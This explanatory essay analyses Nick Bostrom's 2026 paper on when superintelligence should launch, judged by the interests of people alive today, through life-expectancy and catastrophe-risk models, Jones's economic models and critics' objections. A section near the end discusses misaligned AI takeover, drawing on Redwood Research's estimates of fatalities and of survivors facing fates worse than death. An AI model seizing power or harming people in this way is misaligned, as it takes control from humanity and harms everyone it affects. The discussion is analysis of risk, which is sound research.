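# When should superintelligence arrive, judged by the interests of people alive today?

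## What is being asked, and what is needed to follow the answers?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It might cure most diseases and reverse ageing if it works as intended, but it might kill everyone if it doesn't. About 170,000 people die each day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the danger of the technology that could prevent most of them. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but many people alive now would die during the wait. The question is which arrival date would be best for people alive today.

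Debates about this often run three questions together:

- Whether to build superintelligence at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban with no end date. (Bostrom reads even them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.)
- When to launch it. Someone can think that humanity should build superintelligence and still want to wait thirty years.
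- For whose sake to choose the date. The living have a few decades left, while humanity as a whole could last for millions of years, so a delay that is ruinous for the living may cost humanity almost nothing.

"Launch" means the moment when people put superintelligence to full use. Bostrom grants that there may be no such moment, only a series of advances and deployments. He treats launch as a single event because this makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the main points to carry over to messier cases.

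Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building AGI, meaning AI at about human level, to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. (He does not separate AGI sharply from superintelligence.) Without the operation, the patient has perhaps some months to live, with a small daily risk of death that keeps adding up. The operation brings a much larger risk of dying at once, but many healthy years if it succeeds. Whether and when to operate depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and the chance that a better surgeon will turn up. Bostrom rejects some writers' comparison of building AGI to Russian roulette because humanity, unlike someone who declines to play, is not already safe. The bypass analogy fits the structure of the choice well, though less well in that the patient takes the risk for one person, while whoever launches superintelligence takes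 it for everybody.

### Whose interests count

On the person-affecting view, an outcome matters because of how it affects particular people, which here means those alive when someone makes the decision. Failing to create happy people is not a loss on this view, because it harms nobody. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible people also counts, even if they never exist.

Suppose a village of 100 people has two options. In the first, everyone lives to 80 and has no children. In the second, everyone lives to 79 and the village has 1,000 happy descendants, who each live to 80. The first option is better by 100 years of life on the person-affecting view, while the second is better by 79,900 years on the impersonal view.

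The person-affecting view counts a stranger on another continent as much as oneself, so it is not the same as selfishness. If everyone died tomorrow, the loss on this view would be some 8 billion lives cut short, which is terrible but finite and fairly easy to compare with deaths from other causes. An impersonal view would also count the loss of every generation that would have followed.

### Hazard, expected value and quality of life

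The mortality hazard is the chance per year of dying. If it stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 1 in 40 gives 40 years. Bostrom uses two such hazards:

| | Hazard per year | Remaining life expectancy | Still alive after 10 years | Still alive after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch (m0) | 1/40, or 2.5% | 40 years | 78% | 37% |
| After a successful launch (m1) | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% | 1,400 years | 99% | 97% |

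The 40 years come from subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73. The 1,400 years are calculated by assuming that everyone keeps the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People of that age die mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom calls the number conservative because superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths too.

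Real hazards of death change with age. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of 8 billion. A constant hazard of 2.5% would mean roughly 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times as many. This is because most people are fairly young and most deaths come late in life. A constant-hazard model therefore overstates how many people die during a short wait, and understates yearly deaths some decades on, when today's young adults are old. For delays of a few years, this biases the model towards launching early.

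The models compare gambles by their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a patient has two years to live without surgery. The operation kills one patient in five and gives the others ten years. The expected value of surgery is 0.8 × 10 = 8 years, against 2 without it. Each patient who has surgery gets either ten years or none, so someone who dislikes gambles may reasonably want better odds than they would if they cared only about the average.

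Years also differ in quality. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by its quality, where 1 usually means full health. If the patient's two years without surgery would be half as good as healthy ones, they are worth 1 QALY. If the ten years after surgery have a weight of 0.9, they are worth 9 QALYs, and the operation has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 QALYs. Surgery is now about seven times as good as no surgery, up from four times when we counted only years. Bostrom adjusts for the quality of life after launch in the same way, assuming in different versions that it is as good as life now, twice as good or ten times as good.

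### Two ways to die

Catastrophe risk is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom notes that it can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Either way, it is narrower than the probability of misalignment (the AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend), because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive.

Everyday causes kill people at different times, and the risk adds up the longer people wait. Catastrophe risk comes all at once, at launch, and safety work may reduce it beforehand. On the person-affecting view, the two risks can be compared by counting expected deaths. With 8 billion people, a 1% catastrophe risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Everyday causes kill that many people in a little under 16 months. So if waiting 16 months would eliminate that 1% risk, launching now and waiting would lead to about the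 same number of expected deaths.

Counting deaths is crude, because most of the people who die during the wait are old and, with present medicine, had few years left. But if a successful launch would have given them centuries more life, an 80-year-old who dies a month before the launch loses about as much as a 20-year-old would. Much of the case for haste assumes that superintelligence would bring rejuvenation, and bring it quickly, so the more a reader doubts this, the weaker that case becomes.

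On the impersonal view, a 1% chance of extinction is not at all comparable to 80 million ordinary deaths. Humanity survives such deaths, as it does now, but a chance of extinction puts all later generations at risk.

### How the question developed

Bostrom made the best-known argument for patience in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which held that, impersonally, even a very long delay can be worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he observed in the book that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, since people alive now may die within the century and advanced technology may save them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that this reason weakens once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI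 Deployment Risk*, weighed a one-off risk at launch against the background risk of waiting, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction. Matthew Barnett has argued in several essays that faster medicine and greater prosperity for billions of living people justify accelerating AI, and that effects over billions of years are too hard to predict to outweigh them. Bostrom's working paper came out in early 2026, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution carried its abstract that February in the post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom says earlier work had mostly taken the impersonal view.

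### What Bostrom's 2026 paper covers

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He then adds safety progress, impatience, quality of life, dislike of risk and safety tests, roughly one at a time. He summarizes the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that for many settings of the models, the best course is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

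Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes only the person-affecting stance. It is also limited to what Bostrom calls "mundane" considerations, the ordinary secular kind that most educated people would not find outlandish. It leaves out "arcane" ones, such as the idea that we live in a computer simulation, the existence of aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and ethics in an infinite universe, which he thinks are important but harder to analyze. In a note at the start of the forum version, he adds that he had planned an impersonal analysis as well, but dropped it for length and might never write it. He also advises readers not to focus too much on the specific numbers.

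He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, for reasons like these. The models assume that someone can choose the date, but nobody has full control over the timing. Attempts to change it may go wrong or have side effects that matter more than the date.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as a possible component of a more complex view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament" where several ethical theories have votes. One critic complained that the paper does not read that way, because it concludes without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy". The complaint is partly fair. The section opens by naming the stance and what it leaves out, but anyone who quotes the surgery sentence alone will lose that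 context. Another commenter expected people to cite the paper loosely as support for acceleration, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

The paper is labelled "version 1.0" and gives a link for future revisions. The forum copy still had that label in August 2026, and no later version seems to have appeared. The two copies differ in at least one place. Bostrom writes in the PDF that it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum text he writes that this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording suits the argument better, because so much depends on quantities that nobody has been able to measure.

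### How near superintelligence is

How much this question matters in practice depends on when superintelligence becomes possible. On his home page, Bostrom calls its birth "presumably not very far off". The most detailed recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote on 10 November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which comes close to superintelligence as defined above.

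Before the update, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the revision was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also made simple extrapolations from several trends, which support the new forecast by giving dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Still, the forecast depends a good deal on one uncertain estimate for one company. They published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

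Others expect a longer wait. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He also thinks AI's contribution to its own improvement probably won't cause an explosion in capability. He wants preparations that would work whether AGI comes next year or after 2040.

The difference between these dates is large for people alive today. If the AI Futures Project is right, someone may have to decide within a year or two whether to launch. If the capability doesn't arrive until the end of 2040, nearly 870 million people will have died by then at the present rate, most of whom are alive now.

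## How high a risk of death would a much longer life justify?

Bostrom's simplest model leaves timing out altogether. Humanity launches superintelligence today or never does, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. Without a launch, people have 40 years left on average, and after a successful one they have 1,400. If p is the catastrophe risk, launching gives each person an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This is better than never launching if

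(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means that p must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 50%, a launch is worth 700 years per person, and at 90% it is still worth 140.

The figure of 1,400 years is based on everyone keeping the death rate of a healthy young adult. Bostrom sets this rate at 0.07% a year, within a range of about 0.05–0.08% for rich countries. The break-even risk changes little across that range, rising from 96.8% at a death rate of 0.08% (1,250 years) to 98% at 0.05% (2,000 years).

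The general version of the model allows for a change in the quality of life. Let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year before and after launch. People can expect q0/m0 QALYs without a launch and (1 − p) × q1/m1 with one, so launching is better if

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Doubling the quality of life after launch therefore does exactly as much as doubling its length. These are the break-even risks for people who now have 40 years left:

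| Life expectancy after launch | Same quality as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 400 years | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The first and last rows are Bostrom's, and the others follow from the same formula. He uses 60 years for the case where superintelligence fails to solve ageing itself.

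Some readers on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper called 1,400 years arbitrary. That's fair, but 400 years would still give a break-even risk of 90%. Doubts about whether the medicine would work also lower the break-even risk less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with their 40. The average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%, because a large enough prize raises the average a lot even when it's unlikely. Anyone who finds 77% absurd may be rejecting the assumption that the 1,400th year is worth as much as the 41st, as people who are risk-averse over life years would.

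A lower quality of life can also rule out a launch. If people lived 60 years afterwards but at half of today's quality, they would have 30 QALYs instead of 40, so even a perfectly safe launch would be a loss.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Both of the usual analogies fit this formula. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette gets back the life they already had, so m1 equals m0, q1 equals q0, and the break-even risk is zero. Suppose the heart patient would live six months without surgery and 17.5 years after a successful operation. The second is 35 times as long as the first, the same ratio as 1,400 years to 40, so the patient's break-even risk is also 97%.

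The analogies differ in what they assume about people who decline the gamble. Hunt and Yampolskiy's 2023 article called building superintelligence riskier than Russian roulette, a game that nobody needs to play. In the surgery analogy, the patient already has a fatal illness. Bostrom makes this point by reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He adds that humanity also faces a continuing risk of extinction from other causes, and he expects that risk to grow as new technologies appear.

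But "everyone dies" has two meanings here. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies at once and leaves no descendants. Bostrom means that each person now alive will die in turn, as in every earlier generation. For any one person, the two may differ little except in when death comes, but only the first would end humanity. The surgery analogy therefore fits the choice as it looks to living people who care about their own survival. It fits humanity's position poorly, because humanity has no known condition that will kill it within decades. Russian roulette is a closer analogy for humanity, although it leaves out everything that humanity could gain.

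The surgery analogy makes the risk look more acceptable in two other ways. Hospitals operate on patients one at a time and would stop if the first ten died, whereas Bostrom's model has a single operation on everyone at once. And a patient who would accept a 90% risk of death rather than go untreated might still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon. The break-even risk compares launching now only with never launching, not with launching later.

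### Richer lives and longer lives

So far the benefit considered has been mostly extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for wealth as well.

The acceptable risk of death depends heavily on risk aversion over consumption, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is above 1, well-being in any one year cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much people consume.

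In Jones's first model, running advanced AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A planner who wants to maximise expected well-being should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because 10% growth then just balances the 1% risk. The time this takes depends on γ:

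- With log utility, consumption must grow about 55-fold before a year of life is worth that much. This takes 40 years, over which the risk of extinction adds up to 33%.
- With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.
- With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

If the AI's risk is 2% a year, even the planner with log utility never switches it on. Growth would be worth that danger only while a year of life was worth less than five times yearly consumption, and it is already worth six times. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%. Doubling a made-up number takes this planner from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none, so the 33% should not be taken as an estimate.

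Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. The planner decides once whether to launch, and a bad launch kills everyone immediately. A good one raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and in some versions it also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest risks that the planner would accept are:

| γ (over consumption) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
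|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

(In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones gives the limit for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less". That is right for 3 but too low for 2.)

With γ at 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate raises it many times over. In Jones's calibration with γ = 3, the average American already has about 92% of the maximum possible well-being in a year, and infinite wealth could add only the remaining 8%. Each extra year of life, though, adds a full year at the present high level. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive to enjoy anything. In Jones's slides, each person dies either of cancer or of AI, and only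 the total risk matters.

If wealth hardly matters, the limit of about 25% comes from comparing the two death rates, after adding 1% a year to each because Jones discounts the future. This gives 1 − (0.5% + 1%)/(1% + 1%), or 25%, and the small gain from extra consumption raises it to 26.5%. Without the added 1%, this is Bostrom's condition, and the limit would be 50%. With Jones's 1% added, Bostrom's own death rates give a limit of 69% rather than 97%. The two models are therefore closer than their headline results, and most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much medicine improves and how much distant years count.

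Bostrom counts only the welfare of existing people, while Jones's planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people who aren't born yet. The 1% is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Including future people makes the planner more careful about extinction if AI brings only wealth. In that case, when Jones gives the future much more weight, the acceptable risk with γ = 3 falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because the planner now gives more weight to the longer lives of all later generations.

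Jones acknowledges a weakness in this approach. The planner treats a certainty that 10% of people will die as equal to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse and would want lower limits on the risk. Counting future people doesn't fix this in his model, because births are a constant share of the population, so if 10% of people die, every later generation is 10% smaller too. In reality, the survivors could have more children and restore the population, which is impossible after extinction.

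Jones doesn't offer the results as predictions or advice. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he worries that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The difference between the results at γ = 1 and γ = 3 gives some idea of how much that could matter.

### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live longer

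Bostrom's model also treats a chance of extinction the same as the death of an equal share of humanity, since catastrophe risk can mean the expected share of people killed. One forum reader objected with a case in which someone could give 3% of humanity 1,400 years of life each by killing the other 97% today. The 240 million or so survivors would have 336 billion years between them, while all 8 billion people would have 320 billion if nobody did anything. The killing would therefore be a small improvement under the now-or-never model.

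Almost everyone would find the massacre horrifying. Choosing the survivors by lottery, or sparing whole groups of family and friends, would make it less unfair but no less horrible. The reader then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the massacre leaves 240 million people who can have descendants, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody.

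Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. He did not mean it to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how years are distributed between people and whether extra years lose value, so he goes on to more complicated models. He also gave two reasons why the cases might differ morally. Killing people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are equally good. And a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which matters to some egalitarians.

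The first part of the reply is right about the logic, but Bostrom headed the table with these numbers "Acceptable AI-risk", so it's understandable that readers took them that way. The distinction between killing and letting die is less convincing, because in the model somebody decides to launch knowing the odds, which isn't much like standing by. The point about inequality marks a real difference, but it favours the gamble only because the likely outcome is that everyone dies, which leaves no one better off than anyone else.

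The reader also pointed out that the later models have the same problem with smaller percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in Bostrom's next model still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone. People would also reject killing 32% of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest, so the objection still applies with more realistic numbers. It shows that "we should do this" doesn't follow from "this raises average life expectancy". Bostrom disclaims that inference, but a policymaker in a hurry might well make it.

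People may not want to take this gamble themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the paper, guesses that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would run for the chance to live to the age of 1,000, wouldn't name even 1% and would think the question mad. He has no survey to support this. He separately complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

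### Failures that leave people alive

The worst possible result in the now-or-never model is death, which counts as zero. Bostrom's formula requires positive quality weights both before and after launch, so it cannot represent a life worse than death. Several forum readers thought this was a serious omission. One argued that a near miss at alignment could be worse than a complete failure, for instance if a powerful few made the AI obey them and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that nobody would need human servants once machines were better at everything, though that wouldn't stop people who enjoy dominating others.

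Such outcomes are relevant even to a paper about "mundane" considerations, because people already live through things that they consider worse than death. Death limits how long that harm lasts today, but medicine that could keep a healthy person alive for 1,400 years could presumably keep a prisoner alive that long too.

Adding this possibility to the formula is easy. Let s be the chance that a launch leads to lives worse than death, and let D be the number of good years that would be needed to cancel out one such life. With quality otherwise unchanged, launching is better than never launching if

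(1 − p − s) × 1,400 − s × D > 40

where p is still the chance that everyone dies. The break-even value of p is then about 97% − s × (1 + D/1,400). If the bad outcome lasts for 1,400 years and each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, then D is 1,400. It would be ten or a hundred times larger if the years were that much worse, or if there were that many more of them.

| Chance of the worse outcome (s) | D = 1,400 | D = 14,000 | D = 140,000 |
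|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | Never launch |
| 5% | 87% | 42% | Never launch |
| 10% | 77% | Never launch | Never launch |

With the mildest of these assumptions, little changes. With the harshest, a 1% chance is enough to rule out a launch that has no risk of killing anyone. Nobody has a good estimate of either s or D, so it would be wrong to treat any one cell as the answer. But the calculation works the same way as the one above, where a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years justified a 77% risk of death, so it would be inconsistent to count small chances of enormous benefits but not of enormous harms.

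On the other hand, Bostrom's 97% is the highest tolerable chance that AI kills everyone, and a misaligned superintelligence might take over without doing so. He writes that the tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%".

For this he cites, among others, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* by Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of complete extinction. The main reason to think many would survive is that keeping them alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI might therefore spare people even if it, or someone it traded with, had only a faint preference for human survival. But a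 faint preference would not stop it from killing people if that helped it seize power. Redwood Research calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and one commenter there gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care about people even a little.

Even if half of humanity did survive, the 100% would hold only if the misaligned AI let the survivors live about twice as long as they otherwise would, or much better. When half of all people die at once, the rest need an average of 80 more years at today's quality to match the 40 years that everyone has now. If the AI gave them the full 1,400 years, even at a tenth of today's quality, a launch that was certain to end in takeover would beat never launching. But if those 1,400 years were slightly worse than death, with a quality of −0.1, the tolerable chance of takeover would be 93%, and at −1 it would be 65%. Redwood Research notes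 that survivors could face outcomes as bad as death or worse, and does not count all of these in its estimate of deaths.

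## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

If people can also launch later, the highest risk at which they should launch immediately falls far below 97%. The threshold is about 19% if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

This result comes from the second model in Bostrom's paper, which most of the later models build on. As before, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying per year until launch (m0) and a 1-in-1,400 chance per year afterwards (m1). The model adds the risk of catastrophe if AI is launched today (p0) and a rate of safety progress (g), the share of the remaining risk removed by each year of waiting. If the risk is 50% today and g is 10%, the risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero.

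The algebra is easier with a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), which is about 0.105 when g is 10%. The catastrophe risk after t years is then p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt).

### Expected years of life

If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t))/m1

The first term is the time that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. These are the results for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year:

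| Launch after | Chance of living to see it | Catastrophe risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 100% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 |
| 15 years | 69% | 10% | 876 |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 |

Waiting 30 years makes launching superintelligence almost safe, but more than half of the people alive today die before it happens. On average, people alive today do worse than if someone had launched it immediately with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

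### What balances at the best date

The best date is where the slope of E(t) is zero. Differentiating gives

E′(t) = e^(−m0 × t) × [1 + r × p/m1 − m0 × (1 − p)/m1]

where p is the risk at time t. The factor in front is never zero, so the bracket must be:

1 + r × p/m1 = m0 × (1 − p)/m1

The left side is what people gain from each year of delay, which is the year itself and a safer launch. The right side is what they lose, because some die of ordinary causes and miss the long life they would probably have had. At the best date, with 10% yearly progress, waiting another year lowers the catastrophe risk by about 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth 27.5 years per person, and the extra year of life brings the gain to 28.5. The loss is a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing an 81% chance of 1,400 years of life, which also comes to 28.5.

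Solving for p gives the launch-now threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

With 10% yearly progress, this is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. If today's risk is already below the threshold, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best wait is the time that the risk takes to fall to it:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*)

Without safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97.1%, the same as in the now-or-never model. The two match because waiting is pointless if the launch never gets safer.

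The threshold doesn't depend on how high the risk is today. Someone who starts at a 50% risk and someone who starts at 80% should both launch when it falls to 18.6%, though the second has to wait four and a half years longer. If the model gives a wait of three years today, people who run it again next year will get two, because the risk will have fallen and the threshold won't have moved. A reader who commented on Bostrom's forum post had worried that they would get three years again every year.

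The threshold depends little on how long people could expect to live after launch, unless the medical benefit is small. At 10% yearly progress, the threshold is 17.3% with 400 years instead of 1,400, and would be only 19.2% with endless life. A longer life gives people more to lose both in a failed launch and by dying while they wait. If they could expect just 60 years after launch, the threshold would be 6.4%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be almost eleven years.

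Binder derived nearly the same condition in 2021, but for the survival of humanity. Binder's model replaces Bostrom's yearly risk of death with a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and it ignores any danger after a successful launch, so the threshold is m0/(m0 + r). With a background extinction risk (m0) of 0.1% a year and yearly progress (r) of 10%, the threshold is about 1%. The gap between 1% and 19% comes almost entirely from the difference in background risk, since individuals die much more often than species do.

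### Slow progress and fast progress

These are the best waits at different rates of safety progress. The waits are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Launch-now threshold | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
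| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

(Bostrom's own table has a misprint. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4, as a forum reader found by re-coding the model.)

When the risk starts at 50%, the best wait first lengthens and then shortens as safety progress gets faster. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it only from 50% to 49.5%, while 2.5% of people die, so it's better to launch at once. If it falls by 90% a year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after 20 months hardly any risk is left to remove. The best waits are longest at rates in between, where each year removes enough risk to be worthwhile but it takes many years to remove most of it. For a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is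 never longer than 9.6 years, which is the best wait when the risk falls by 7–8% a year.

The best wait can be about four years whether safety progress is slow or fast, but the risk at launch is very different. If a 50% risk falls by 3% a year, the best wait is 4.4 years, and the launch then has a 44% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 3.9 years, and the chance is 3.4%. When progress is slow, people launch early because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting longer.

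Under a fixed safety standard, slower progress always means a longer wait. If nobody may launch until the risk falls from 50% to 5%, the wait is one year if the risk falls by 90% a year, 22 years at 10%, and 229 years at 1%. In Bostrom's model, however, very slow progress is a reason to accept the danger, because people who will die anyway have little to gain from small improvements in safety.

A lot depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls the productivity of safety research the "one number that nobody knows" behind proposals to slow AI down, and points out that nobody has measured it in units of risk. Gan models how an AI company should divide its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety, and weighs safety gained against danger endured in the same way to decide when a pause is worthwhile.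 In one scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than on data, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months, or cut it by 94% per year.

With that rate and a starting risk of 75%, which the same scenario has for AI development at full speed, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 19 months. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the best wait would be almost eight years. Few people working on AI safety would claim to know the productivity of their research to within a factor of ten. These calculations use Gan's numbers but not Gan's model, in which the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control that can happen in any month, rather than everyone's death at a single launch.

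On Bostrom's assumptions, the benefit of waiting depends on how high the risk is at the start. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, waiting the optimal 9.4 years instead of launching at once raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910. If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the optimal wait is eight months, which raises life expectancy only from 1,120 years to 1,121. The eight-month figure depends on an important assumption about deaths.

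### Testing the constant hazard

Assuming a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year gives the right average remaining lifetime but too many deaths in the first years. The actual death rate is 0.77% per year, according to *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from the French demographic institute INED.

This is a crude death rate, meaning deaths divided by population. As Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains, an older population has a higher crude rate than a younger one even if people of any given age are equally healthy in both. Life expectancy is 79.6 years in Europe and 64.4 in Africa, but Europe's death rate is 1.14% a year and Africa's is 0.75%, because 21% of Europeans are over 65, compared with only 4% of Africans. So the constant-hazard model is wrong to calculate the present death rate as 1 divided by remaining life expectancy.

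This affects the threshold directly, since the balance at the best date involves the people who would die during the next year of waiting. With 0.77% in place of 2.5%, and 10% yearly progress, the threshold is

(0.0077 − 0.0007)/(0.0077 + 0.1054) = 6.2%

instead of 18.6%. This is the reference's own calculation, as are the others in this part. Nobody seems to have published a similar test, and none of the comments under Bostrom's forum post questions the constant hazard. If anything, 0.77% is slightly too high, because it includes babies who are born and die within the same year and so aren't among the people alive at the start.

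It would also be wrong to keep the rate at 0.77%. The people alive today form a closed group that nobody can join, so the group gets older every year and its death rate rises. The condition for the best date still holds if m0 is replaced by h(t), the group's death rate at the time:

p*(t) = (h(t) − m1)/(h(t) + r)

The threshold now rises slowly as the group ages, while the catastrophe risk falls, and the best date is where they meet.

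The best way to find h(t) would be to follow every age group through the United Nations life tables. A simpler way is to assume that the rate starts at 0.77% and grows by a fixed percentage each year, and to choose the percentage so that people still have 40 years left on average. It comes out at 3.7%. The group's death rate is then 1.1% after ten years and takes about 32 years to reach Bostrom's 2.5%. This is how many of the people alive today would have died:

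| Years from now | Constant hazard of 2.5% | Hazard rising from 0.77% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
| 20 | 39% | 20% |
| 30 | 53% | 34% |
| 40 | 63% | 50% |

Both columns describe people with an average of 40 years to live. But in the second, far fewer of them die in the first decade or two, so waiting costs less. The best waits change like this:

| Risk today | Risk removed each year | Best wait, constant hazard | Best wait, rising hazard | Risk at launch, constant hazard | Risk at launch, rising hazard |
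|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | None | 3.4 years | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 8.3 years | 19% | 8% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 7.3 years | 50% | 46% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 14.8 years | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.3 years | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 1.0% | 0.3% |
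| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 32.0 years | 69% | 69% |

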